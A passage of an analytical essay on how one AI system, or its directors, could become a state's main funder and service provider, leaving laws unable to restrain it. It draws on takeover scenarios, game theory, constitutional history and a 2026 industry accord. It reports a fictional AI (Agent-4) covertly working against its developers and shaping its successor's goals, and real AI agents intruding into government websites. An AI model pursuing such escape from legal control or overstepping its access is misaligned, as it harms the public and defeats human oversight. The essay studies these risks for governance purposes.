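# Concentration of power in a single AI system, and why the law may fail to restrain it once the public depends on it

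## The scenario and the words used for it

In the study of AI risk, a threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about. In one such model, an AI system becomes the main source of a country's public income and services. The system, or the small group that directs it, makes taxes unnecessary, pays everyone an income and runs the hospitals well. When the legislature later passes a law to limit it, the law has no effect.

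The model belongs to a wider literature on how AI could concentrate power. That literature also covers AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes a government using machines instead of soldiers, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their work. The intelligence curse is the idea that governments living on AI revenue lose their reason to look after their people. The scenario of a single generous provider is unusual among these because hardly anyone need be worse off along the way. Most people might be richer and healthier than before, and might vote for every step.

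### The scenario in stages

In this scenario, one company's AI system does office work, engineering and research in a mid-sized democracy more cheaply than any rival's. A human workforce grows slowly because people take years to train and refuse some kinds of work, and because firms get unwieldy beyond a certain size. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, explained in a March 2026 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that most of these limits don't apply to AI labour, since whoever has the money for more computing power can run more copies. The company therefore uses its profits to add AI workers almost at once, those workers earn it more profits, and its rivals fall behind.

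Then public bodies start to buy the system's services. The tax office is short of staff and uses it to process returns. The health service uses it for scheduling and later for diagnosis, and the pension agency uses it for payments. Each contract saves money, and the services improve. These are separate procurement decisions, each sensible at the time, and no minister ever decides that one supplier should run the state. After some years, nobody in the old departments remembers how to do the work.

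By now the company earns so much that it offers to cover the public budget. Parliament abolishes income tax and then sales tax, and the public welcomes both changes. Every adult then starts to receive a monthly payment.

Eventually parliament passes a law that the system's directors dislike. For example, it might forbid one supplier to run both the payment network and police dispatch, and give the company a year to hand one of them over. The company hands over neither within the year, and a court finds a breach and orders it to comply. The ministers who would have to enforce the order then discover that the bailiffs' wages go through the payment network, that the treasury has no other income, and that every voter's monthly payment would stop if the system did. The company keeps running both services, although the law has not been repealed.

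No country has gone through this sequence, and the last step in particular is a guess about how people would behave. Everyday speech also conflates several things that are distinct in this scenario, so the discussion needs a separate word for each.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the imagined country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controlling system | The AI system that supplies a decisive share of public income, services or administration, together with whoever directs it, if anyone does | The company's AI and its handful of directors |
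| Restraint | The power of a legislature, court or public to make the controlling system stop or change against its will | A judge orders the company to give up police dispatch, and it does |
| Legal constraint | A rule of law that limits what the controlling system may do, whether or not anyone can enforce it | The statute that the company ignores |
| Leverage | Something the controlling system needs and others can withhold, such as taxes, labour, votes or obedience | Electricians without whom the data centres would stop |
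| Visible benefits | Gains that people notice and credit to the controlling system | A monthly payment that arrives under the company's name |
| Dependence | The condition in which losing the system's services would cost people more than they are willing to bear | A diabetic who detests the company and gets insulin only through it |
| Fallback | Another supplier or method that could take over if the system were switched off | A second firm whose software could run the hospitals next week |
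| Rentier state | A state that lives on income from a resource or other outside source and not on taxing its people | A neighbouring kingdom that pays its way from oil |
| Fiscal bargaining | The exchange in which rulers grant representation to obtain taxes | The country's medieval king, who called a parliament because he needed money for a war |
| Domination | Being subject to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does | Citizens whose payments the directors could stop tomorrow and never have |
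| Lock-in | A state of affairs that can no longer be reversed, or that will last extremely long | The same arrangement two centuries on, with no one left who could end it |

The diabetic in the table shows why support and dependence need separate names. An opinion poll would count this person as an opponent of the company, but in a referendum the same person would probably vote against switching the system off.

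The gap between legal constraint and restraint already exists on a smaller scale. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), a paper on digital statecraft, describes states that have formal authority over digital systems but lack the technical means to use it. The problem is worst in poorer countries, which often rely on infrastructure that others control and face companies with far more lawyers and engineers than their regulators. These are cases of weak state capacity, and a supplier that openly refused to obey would be a different and harder test of the law.

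A country has not reached lock-in if it could still choose to rebuild its tax office, even if doing so would take ten miserable years.

### Where the idea comes from

The most general earlier concept of the scenario is the singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain (Bostrom's examples are taxation and the allocation of territory).

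The definition leaves open who the agency is and whether its rule is good. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) would all qualify, and the machine might be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom saw real advantages in a good singleton, which could end arms races. A bad one would lack the usual correctives, because there would be no independent countries outside it. When a country is badly run today, better-run countries overtake it, some of its people leave, its neighbours may invade, and reformers can point to a working model abroad.

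An AI system that controls one country is not yet a singleton, because neighbouring countries can still correct it until it becomes too powerful for them. Bostrom wrote little about how a public would come to accept a singleton, beyond suggesting that support might grow if nothing else could solve the world's coordination problems.

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, imagined one route to this concentration of power in a story in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, also published in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team, a group inside a technology company, builds an AI that can improve its own design. The AI first earns money from small online tasks, doubling its stake every eight hours until it makes nearly a million dollars a day. It then produces films and later inventions, which the team sells through companies that nobody can trace back to it. Over the following years, robots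 replace most workers in manufacturing, transport and farming. The companies hire many of these people for community projects and run schools, health care and day care in poorer regions. The companies' free news channels become the most trusted in the world.

A political programme grows out of this, with seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Its hidden purpose is to erode every existing centre of power. Tax cuts shrink the state, and the companies take over the services it drops and run them better, which leaves the left with little to object to. Parties that adopt the slogans win by landslides. In the end a single umbrella organisation, the Humanitarian Alliance, has a budget far larger than those of all governments combined, and many people feel more loyal to it than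 to their own government.

Goodwill on this scale costs little. In Tegmark's scenario, the poorest half of humanity earned about 4 percent of the world's income before the AI arrived, so doubling their income would have cost another 4 percent.

The story is a weaker guide to what happens when a government resists. The Omegas rely on concealment throughout and take their AI's advice on whom to bribe. They never have to defy a law passed against them, because by the time a parliament might want to pass one, a friendly party is running it. The few rulers who do hold out fall to coups or uprisings, which the story covers in a single sentence.

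In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar described how power could become concentrated without a secret plan of this kind. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but small groups inside the parties pick the candidates, increasingly with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over what the state will hand out, and the one offering the nicest "material sops" wins. People go along because they are getting rich. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes. Hadshar expects that people in such a country would still vote, but that their votes would stop affecting the decisions that matter.

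She also expects governments to make some effort to redistribute the new wealth, though not necessarily in the best way, and she worries that poor countries may get nothing. Even where the money arrives, she is not fully reassured, because people who live on handouts depend on the good intentions of whoever pays and, unlike workers, cannot strike.

Her written profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, tells a similar story with dates. In 2029 a fictional company, Apex AI, automates AI research. The US government, fearing China, pools American AI development under a council, and Apex secures three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival joint control of 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's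 technology, predict collapse if the president goes ahead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could take over openly but have no need to.

In this version, the government still collects taxes, but from a few companies instead of from everyone as before. A government that cannot afford to lose its main taxpayer may be in much the same position as one that collects no taxes.

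In the profile, Hadshar calls the economic routes to concentrated power "quite speculative" and the outcome far from guaranteed. Competition might keep capable models in many hands, and today's institutions and the many powerful people who stand to lose might resist in time. She told her interviewer that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI never advanced beyond its level of early 2026.

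### Three versions: an AI, its owners or a state

"Whoever directs it, if anyone does" covers very different cases. The controlling system might be an AI that pursues its own goals, an AI that a few people direct, or a state whose administration and forces run on AI.

AI 2027, a detailed forecast from April 2025 written as a story, illustrates the case of an AI with its own goals. Researchers at a fictional company find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A joint committee of company and government representatives has the authority to stop using it, but votes 6 to 4 to continue because a Chinese competitor is two months behind and the evidence is circumstantial. Agent-4 then designs its successor to have a single aim, which is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

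The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks that concern about runaway machines has drawn attention away from the case in which people stay in control of them. He uses the example of an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* about a superintelligent yogurt. The yogurt gives the American government instructions for clearing the national debt within a year and warns that any deviation will wreck the economy. The government deviates, the economy collapses, and the yogurt, which had foreseen all this, demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue. Carvalho takes the yogurt to stand for the economic and political elite that will come out of the AI revolution, rather than for AI itself, as most viewers would, and asks who will control the people who control the AI. He presents his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with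 very bad consequences.

In Hadshar's example of a state that runs on AI, a head of state has the government's and military's AI systems trained to be loyal to that leader personally rather than to the constitution. This doesn't require a runaway technical lead, because several competing companies could supply the systems.

Some of the reasoning about controlling systems applies to all three. A ruler that needs no workers can ignore a strike, whether the ruler is a machine, a board of directors or a president. Switching off a hospital system causes the same number of deaths whoever gives the system orders. Hadshar separates humans in power from AIs in power mainly for analytical convenience, and does not consider the distinction very important.

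For other arguments the version matters a good deal:

- **Enforcement.** A court can imprison directors and seize their houses. It has no comparable hold on an AI with its own goals. With a state that runs on AI, the body that breaks the law is also the body that is supposed to enforce it.
- **Taxes.** Only a state can repeal a tax. A company has to persuade a parliament to do it, as the Omegas did through elections. For the same reason the record of oil-rich states is fairly direct evidence about a state that lives on AI income and only an analogy for a private provider.
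- **Gifts and rights.** A company's payments to the public are gifts unless some law or contract turns them into a duty. A state's payments are often legal entitlements from the start.
- **Duration.** Directors and presidents die, and before that they quarrel. An AI need do neither, and Hadshar's profile raises the possibility that a government of AI systems could preserve a dead ruler's values indefinitely.
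- **Moral wrong.** Domination is a relation to someone who could interfere. Whether software with no one behind it can dominate anybody is a puzzle that does not come up when a board of directors is in charge.

The versions overlap. The council in the Apex story mixes officials with executives. The committee in AI 2027 wrongly believes that it directs Agent-4. People living under a controlling system might not be able to tell which version it was.

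### The argument in seven premises

Stripped of its stories, the threat model is an argument with seven premises.

1. One AI system comes to supply most of a country's public income and services.
2. It ends taxes and pays subsidies.
3. The people who receive these benefits support the system, or fear what they would lose without it.
4. The legislature loses its leverage, because the system no longer needs the money and approval that a legislature can withhold.
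5. The public loses its own leverage, because the system needs neither its labour nor its soldiers.
6. A law without leverage behind it does not bind.
7. The condition lasts.

If all seven hold, no legislature, court or public can restrain the controlling system, and this remains so for a very long time.

A chain of seven premises is weaker than it seems when told as a story. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all seven would hold only about one time in five (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21). The 80 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these chances. The calculation also slightly understates the argument's strength, because not every premise is essential. In the Apex story, premise 2 is half false and the president still backs down.

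Premise 1 is far from true now. According to September 2025 figures in Hadshar's profile, no company earned as much as 1 percent of the world's output. Several firms lead the field, though even some of their heads dislike how few there are. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an interviewer that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", Fortune (2026) reported.

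Premise 3 is harder to refute than it looks because it requires only that people be grateful or frightened. Evidence that handouts fail to win gratitude would count against only the first possibility, since frightened people protect a system as effectively as grateful ones do.

Premises 4 and 5 rest on a claim about why states listen to their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states have needed their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and that this need may have done more than elections to keep governments responsive. If states no longer need their citizens, they may become less responsive to them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that language models process), compares a state funded by taxes on AI capital with a rentier state funded by oil. The technology critic Tristan Harris asked in Fortune (2026) whether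 the state still needs humans once AI supplies its GDP. Hadshar's interviewer pointed out that democracies already give the vote to pensioners and the unemployed, who contribute little to output. Hadshar agreed that values as well as economic interest decide who has political power, but she doubts that values alone would protect people's power, partly because only a minority of the world's people live in democracies now.

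The sources differ on premise 7. Bostrom thought that a singleton "might be perpetually stable". Hadshar is sceptical of claims that such rule would last forever, but adds that even ten years of it would be bad enough to be worth preventing. If premise 7 is false and the other premises are true, the result is a bad period that eventually ends.

The answer to the title question depends on premise 6, which is a claim about law more than about AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) presents an extreme version, in which the power of autonomous AI neither comes from the law nor needs legal permission, so that law and the state that enforces it decline as that power grows. The seven-premise argument requires only the weaker claim that a statute stops working once nobody who backs it has anything the controlling system needs. However, many governments obey courts that command no troops and control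 no budget. If they do so for reasons other than leverage, premise 6 is false as stated.

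## What makes a law binding on a powerful body

James Madison, a principal drafter of the United States Constitution, doubted that writing down a limit on power would make anyone obey it. In Federalist No. 48, part of a series of essays from 1787 and 1788 urging New Yorkers to accept the Constitution, he asked whether it was enough to mark the boundaries between the branches of government and trust to "these parchment barriers". Legislatures in two states had already crossed such boundaries. Virginia's constitution required the legislative, executive and judicial powers to stay separate, but its legislature kept deciding disputes that belonged to the judges and telling the governor what to do. In Pennsylvania, a council that met in 1783 and 1784 to look for breaches of the state constitution found that the legislature had committed many, such as passing laws without first printing them for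 the public to read.

Madison worried about legislatures, which he thought especially dangerous because they alone could tax people. In the AI scenario the legislature is the weak party, but his worry applies to any body strong enough to ignore written limits on its power. His remedy, in Federalist No. 51, was to give the members of each branch both the means and the personal motives to resist the others. This works between bodies that need one another. Congress needs a president to carry out its laws, and a president needs Congress for money. An AI system in control that needed nothing from either would not be restrained in this way.

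### The tools of restraint

A legal system has five main tools for restraining a powerful body, and each of them ends with particular people doing something.

| Tool | Who must act | What they need from the body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | A majority of legislators, then the officials who apply the law | Accurate information about what the body does |
| Budget | The legislature, and a treasury that stops paying | That it lives on the money they withhold |
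| Court order | Someone who sues, a judge, and police or bailiffs | Property or people within the court's reach |
| Dismissal | Whoever has the right to appoint, and staff who will follow the successor | Passwords, records and know-how |
| Force | Soldiers or police who are willing to go in | Buildings and machines they can seize without stopping vital services |

Each tool weakens when the body can withhold what the last column lists. Legislators who cannot find out what a company's models do will write ineffective rules, and a budget cut hurts only a body that depends on that money.

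Courts are the hardest case for premise 6, because they seem to bind governments without any leverage of their own. Alexander Hamilton wrote in Federalist No. 78 that judges have neither force nor will and rely on the executive even to carry out their rulings. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia had no right to imprison the missionary Samuel Worcester for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. Georgia kept him in prison until the following January, when the governor pardoned him. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock high school, despite a federal court's desegregation order. President Eisenhower sent more than a thousand soldiers, and the students went in. The judges had no troops in either case, and the Little Rock order took effect because the president chose to use his to enforce it.

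People usually obey courts without soldiers forcing them to. When the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over his White House tapes in July 1974, he complied, and the tapes ended his presidency two weeks later. The Court's leverage came from Congress. A House committee was about to vote on impeaching him, and open defiance would probably have decided the matter against him.

A dismissal can fail for lack of the same backing. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board clearly had the right to do this. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

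These cases overcome the simplest objection to premise 6, but they also make the premise more complicated. A court or legislature with no leverage of its own can still bind a powerful body, as long as other people have leverage and will use it to enforce the law.

A powerful body may also obey the law when no one has leverage over it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished being obliged to do something, as a gunman's victim is, from having an obligation to do it. Hart thought that in a working legal system, at least the officials treat the rules as standards that they and their colleagues ought to follow, whether or not anyone would make them. If the directors of a controlling system regarded statutes this way, the statutes would bind them, so premise 6 is too strong as stated. But this obedience lasts only as long as the attitude does, and the next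 directors may not share it. If they don't, obedience again depends on whether people with leverage will act.

### Weingast's coordination game

People who use leverage to defend a law have to give something up, and doing it alone is dangerous. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) builds a theory of limited government on this difficulty, treating how citizens police rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits when it is in their interest to do so. They have that interest when citizens with quite different stakes would still act together against a breach.

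The theory takes the form of a game with one ruler and two groups, A and B. The numbers below come from *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), a study in which people played a version of the game in a laboratory.

1. The ruler chooses whether to violate the rights of A, of B, of both or of neither.
2. Each group decides whether to resist or give in, without knowing what the other will do.
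3. If both resist, the violation fails. If only one does, it succeeds.

A successful violation costs the victim 6 units. The ruler gains only 3 of them, because half of what it seizes goes to waste. Resistance is costly whether or not it works, and for the arithmetic here the cost can be 1. If the ruler attacks both groups, A's gains and losses are these:

| | B resists | B gives in |
| --- | --- | --- |
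| A resists | −1 | −7 |
| A gives in | −6 | −6 |

If A expects B to resist, A should resist too, since losing 1 is better than losing 6. If A expects B to give in, A should also give in, since losing 6 is better than losing 7. B faces the same choice. The same people under the same law may therefore unite in opposition or not resist at all, depending on what each group expects of the other. A constitution can help by settling in advance what counts as a violation. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) adopts this idea from Weingast and argues that the success of a ruler who breaks the limits depends on whether the public can recognise the breach and respond together.

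The ruler does better by attacking only A and passing 1 of the 3 captured units to B as a subsidy. If B gives in, it gains 1 whether or not A resists. If B resists alongside A, the violation fails, and B gets no subsidy and loses 1 by resisting. If B resists alone, it gets the subsidy but loses 1 by resisting, so it breaks even. B therefore does best by giving in. A can work this out, and resisting alone would only raise its loss from 6 to 7, so A gives in as well and the ruler keeps the other 2 units.

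In a single round, the ruler didn't need the subsidy to keep B from resisting. Without it, B would still have lost 1 by resisting and nothing by standing aside. A selfish B has a reason to help A only if the ruler might target B next.

Suppose, then, that there is one later round. If B helps A now, the two groups stand together afterwards and the ruler leaves them alone. If B does not help, there is a probability *p* that the ruler attacks B later, and B then loses 6 with nobody to help it. With a subsidy of *s*, giving in is worth *s* − 6*p* to B, and resisting is worth −1. The subsidy breaks the joint resistance when

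*s* > 6*p* − 1.

If B thinks its chance of being the next victim is one in six, the break-even subsidy is zero. At one in three, the subsidy is 1, the payment in Cason and Mui's version. At two in three, it is 3, which is everything the ruler took from A, so the ruler gains nothing by buying B off.

That ceiling exists because the ruler in the game pays its subsidies out of plunder. A controlling system would pay them out of its own earnings, so it could offer both A and B far more than 3. It might not need to, because if it had treated everyone well for years, most people would put *p* close to zero, and a small payment or none would be enough. But a payment weakens resistance only if it would stop when the resistance succeeded, because people who expect to keep the money either way have the same reasons to resist as before.

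Weingast thought that repeated play would help, since group B could defend group A today in the hope that A would defend B tomorrow. Cason and Mui pointed out that a ruler can also remember which beneficiaries resisted, and can victimise them later. B may then fail to defend A, even if B dislikes the arrangement, for fear that A will not defend B in return. In the laboratory, leaders targeted beneficiaries who had resisted in earlier rounds, and even with repetition they chose to divide the groups at least half the time. When the experimenters shuffled the labels so that the leader could not tell who had resisted before, beneficiaries resisted significantly more often.

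Communication helped more than repetition did. The players could privately signal their intentions to each other, and joint resistance depended heavily on whether the beneficiary signalled that it would resist. *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) replaced each individual player with a group and found the same rates of resistance and of divide-and-conquer. In earlier one-round experiments on the same game, leaders who could read the players' messages used them to choose their victims. Players in a laboratory don't risk prison or losing a place on a hospital list, so the exact rates mean little outside it. The effects of secrecy are still worth taking seriously, because a public organising against a controlling system might have to use networks that the system runs.

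Administrators, like citizens, have to coordinate, and Dragu and Polborn apply similar reasoning to them. Officials who are ordered to violate someone's rights will wonder whether their colleagues will go along. If everybody knows what the law forbids, and knows that everybody else knows it, the law can shape those expectations and so affect whether the government complies. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, gives a reason why even an autocrat might accept some restraint. A leader needs supporters, who will not take risks for someone who may cheat them once the danger has passed. The leader therefore needs a court or council where they can judge how he treats them.

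Both mechanisms depend on human staff. A controlling system that does its work with software has few administrators who could refuse together and few supporters it needs to reassure, so premise 6 becomes more plausible as automation increases.

According to *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta*, economists broadly agree that a constitution can enforce itself only if it sets clear public limits, rests on an exchange that benefits both ruler and citizens, and serves the interests of the politically important groups. King John's charter of 1215 lasted about ten weeks before the pope annulled it at John's request. The version his son Henry III issued in 1225, in return for a tax, survived. An AI system in control could fairly easily meet the requirements about clarity and group interests. The exchange is harder, because it is not obvious what the public could offer the system.

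### When written rights change conduct

If law works by coordinating people, constitutional rights should matter most where people are already organised. Two large studies comparing constitutions with how governments behave broadly support this.

David Law and Mila Versteeg's *Sham Constitutions* (2013) compares the rights promised in constitutions around the world with the records of the governments concerned. It calls a constitution a sham if it promises many rights and the government respects few of them, and weak if it promises few rights and the government respects few. The study shows how wide the gap between text and conduct can be, but we can't tell from the gap alone whether the text made any difference, since the same government might have behaved even worse without it.

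In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg studied whether writing a right into a constitution leads governments to respect it, using statistics from most of the world's countries, case studies and survey experiments. They found little sign that it helped for rights that people exercise as individuals, such as free speech or freedom from torture. It helped more for rights that people exercise through organisations, including the right to form a union or a political party and the freedom of religious groups. A union has members, money and lawyers with which to defend the right to form unions, and a motive to do so because it may cease to exist without that right. Even these rights, in their account, tend to slow a determined government down and seldom stop it.

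Countries with strong unions may be the ones that write union rights into their constitutions, which weakens the statistical evidence. The case studies only partly address this problem. But the finding fits Weingast's theory well, because an organisation has solved much of the coordination problem before any violation happens.

A law meant to limit a controlling AI system has a better chance of working if it gives some standing organisation the right to inspect the system and to sue, and a reason to do so. If the law only prohibits certain conduct, scattered individuals have to notice a breach and find each other. It is less clear which organisations would still be strong enough for this role. Unions lose members when jobs disappear, which leaves parties, churches, professional bodies and perhaps rival companies.

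### Augustus and the laws of the Roman Republic

Augustus, Rome's first emperor, is the classic case of a ruler who kept most of the legal order in place but was no longer restrained by it. The historian Tacitus, writing about a century after Augustus's death, says in the *Annals* (1.2) that he won over the soldiers with gifts, the people with grain and everyone with the pleasures of peace. He then gradually took over the functions of the Senate, the magistrates and the laws.

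Augustus listed many of the gifts in the *Res Gestae*, the record of achievements he left to be published after his death. On several occasions he gave about 400 sesterces each to at least 250,000 people in the city of Rome. He also put a total of 150 million sesterces of his own money into the public treasury on four occasions. He claimed to have had no more legal power than his colleagues in each office he held. This was roughly defensible as a statement about titles, because the Senate still met, consuls took office every year, and the Senate and people had voted him his powers by regular procedures.

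An episode in 22 BC closely resembles the modern scenario. The historian Cassius Dio reports that during a food shortage, a crowd shut the senators in their meeting house and threatened to burn it down unless they made Augustus dictator. He refused the title but accepted charge of the grain supply. He already controlled Egypt, one of Rome's main sources of grain, as his own province. Tacitus (*Annals* 2.59) reports that he barred senators from entering it without permission so that nobody could use it to starve Italy.

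Augustus won power through violence, and his gifts of bread helped him keep it. Tacitus adds that he met no opposition because the boldest men had already died, in battle or in the proscriptions, when the regime published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill. The more readily the surviving nobles obeyed, the more wealth and office they gained, much like group B in Weingast's game. A public will also not coordinate to defend a legal limit that never did anything for it. Tacitus says the people of the provinces did not mind the change, because the old laws had never given them much protection from greedy officials.

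Augustus also differed from a controlling system because he needed an army. In AD 6 he introduced a 5 percent inheritance tax on citizens to pay for soldiers' pensions, despite complaints from senators, whose approval he could do without. Soldiers kept their leverage after his death. Officers of the imperial guard killed the emperor Caligula in AD 41, and guardsmen then put Claudius on the throne. No court or statute removed an emperor in these years, but the armed men he needed could. The case supports the weaker form of premise 6, that a law stops binding a ruler when nobody who backs it has anything the ruler needs. It gives much less support to the idea that generosity alone can bring this about.

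### The White House Accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Other executives at the meeting, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, did not sign.

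The document does contain duties. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which sets out "four layers of controls and audits". Each company is to monitor the abilities and alignment of its models and make sure they do not break into technical systems. An internal team is to check that the controls work, and so is an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the reports and see that the problems get fixed.

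National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the agreement creates no legal requirement or penalty and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The agreement sets no standards for the auditors' qualifications or independence, and the companies need not publish the auditors' findings. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) adds that no public authority receives the reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be.

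California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, is a binding statute that covers some of the same subjects.

| | White House Accord | California's act, as signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents |
| Who receives reports | The company's own board committee | The state's Office of Emergency Services, for incidents |
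| Time limit for reports | None | 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent danger to life |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Who enforces it | Nobody named | The state's attorney general |

In the threat model's terms, California's act is a legal constraint and the Accord is not. But the act may not enable California to restrain a company. A million-dollar penalty is a small expense for any of the six signatories, and a company might treat it as a fee. The attorney general could bring repeated cases, but only as long as the state was willing to be in serious conflict with the company.

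The Accord has some value even without a penalty. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and the text states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

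The Accord's greater weakness may be that it has no published audits and no common standard for them, so a company could fall well short of its terms and outsiders would have little evidence of it. In Weingast's theory, citizens can act together against a breach only if they can see it and agree that it is one. Even a document without sanctions could help them act together if its terms were precise and the audit results were public.

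### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design AI agents to comply with a broad set of laws even when the person in charge tells them not to. Governments have always acted through people, some of whom refuse unlawful orders. Replacing officials with AI agents that did whatever their principals wanted, which the article calls perfect henchmen, would remove this check. O'Keefe and colleagues would also have the law place duties directly on AI agents, which does not require giving the agents rights. They think the case for making law-following design a condition of use is strongest in government.

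If it worked, the proposal would supply a machine version of Hart's official, who follows rules without being forced to. Suppose a court orders a company to hand over control of police dispatch, and the directors tell their AI to keep running it anyway. A law-following system would refuse, and the directors would have no staff who knew how to run the service without it. The court would not need troops or a budget to enforce its order. This is the most direct answer to premise 6 that anyone has suggested for the version of the scenario in which a few people direct the system, because it makes the system itself the obstacle to breaking the law.

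Somebody would have to verify that the system had this disposition, and stop the directors from retraining it or quietly replacing it. Current AI agents don't inspire much confidence. Görgen recounts that in mid-2026 OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that researchers at an independent lab discovered the intrusions before the company did. Another of its agents broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. If the controlling system is an AI with goals of its own, its makers have already failed to instil obedience to law, so the proposal describes an aim but leaves open how to achieve it.

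The law may also have gaps. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, note that the American doctrines on due process and on delegating public power assume that decision-makers are human. An AI agent that wanted to obey these rules might find that nobody had worked out what they require of it.

The problem is harder if the directors change the law instead of breaking it. Augustus, for example, received his powers by vote. A parliament whose voters all live on the system's payments could pass an act allowing one company to run both the payment network and police dispatch. A law-following AI would carry out the new act as faithfully as the old one. It might refuse to rig the vote or blackmail members, which would be a valuable protection, but it would have no grounds to refuse the result of a lawful vote. Constitutional clauses that need a supermajority to amend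 would slow this down, as long as the courts kept interpreting them in the usual way.

It also matters whose interpretation of the law the AI follows. In August 2002, lawyers at the US Department of Justice advised that harsh interrogation methods, including waterboarding, would not break the federal law against torture. CIA officers relied on that advice, and the department withdrew its main memorandum in 2004. An AI agent that treated the government's own legal advice as final would have acted as those officers did. An agent that waited for a court to rule would be safer, but only while the courts stayed independent. An agent that trusted its own interpretation would let whoever had trained it decide what the law means.

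## Abolishing taxes and the loss of the power of the purse

The power of the purse is a legislature's right to decide which taxes people pay and how the government spends the money. According to Premise 4, a controlling system could make this power worthless by removing the need for taxes. Few parliaments would notice the danger at the time, because abolishing a tax is one of the most popular things they can do.

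The claim that abolishing taxes would weaken legislatures relies on the idea of fiscal bargaining, in which governments answer to legislatures in return for taxes. If that is why they answer to legislatures, a government that no longer needs taxes has little reason to continue. But fiscal bargaining may explain only how parliaments began. In that case, elections and constitutional habits might keep a legislature powerful long after taxes are abolished.

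### Why rulers bargained with taxpayers

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, explained why rulers often raised more money by bargaining with taxpayers than by using force. A tax collector can easily find a wheat field, but a merchant can ship silver out of reach. The ruler collects more of the silver if the merchant is willing to pay, and can increase that willingness by making concessions on policy. Owners of more mobile wealth can therefore get better terms.

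In an example with invented numbers, a king needs 20 more units for a war, and the farmers already pay all they can. The merchants own 100 units. If he taxes them at a rate *t*, they hide a share 2*t* of their wealth, so he collects 100*t*(1 − 2*t*), which is at most 12.5 units, at a rate of 25 percent. He then offers the merchants a council with a veto over trade policy. They now think the government is worth paying for and hide only a share *t*, so he collects 100*t*(1 − *t*). At a rate of 50 percent this is 25 units, twice as much as before and enough for the war. The farmers get no council, because they cannot hide their fields and their goodwill would bring in nothing extra.

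Suppose the king also owns a silver mine that yields 10 units. With that and the 12.5 units he can take from the merchants without their consent, he has enough for the war and doesn't need a council. He would still like the extra 12.5 units, but he would have to give up control of trade policy to get them. If the mine yielded 1,000 units, the extra 12.5 would hardly matter to him. A ruler's outside income can therefore end the bargain while people are still paying taxes.

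Around 1910, Kuwait's ruler, Mubarak, raised taxes on the pearl trade to pay for military campaigns. Several leading merchants sailed to Bahrain, and Mubarak cancelled the taxes to persuade them to return. The political scientist Jill Crystal, in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), found that oil money later made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants.

The model also suggests who would bargain with the government in an automated economy. Bates and Lien wanted to explain how particular parts of the private sector gain control over public policy when a government needs revenue. If most tax came from a few AI companies that could move their profits and models abroad, the government would have to please those companies. Fiscal bargaining would continue, but most of the public would have no part in it. Governments would keep some hold over the data centres, because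 the companies could not move them abroad.

### Charles I without Parliament, 1629 to 1640

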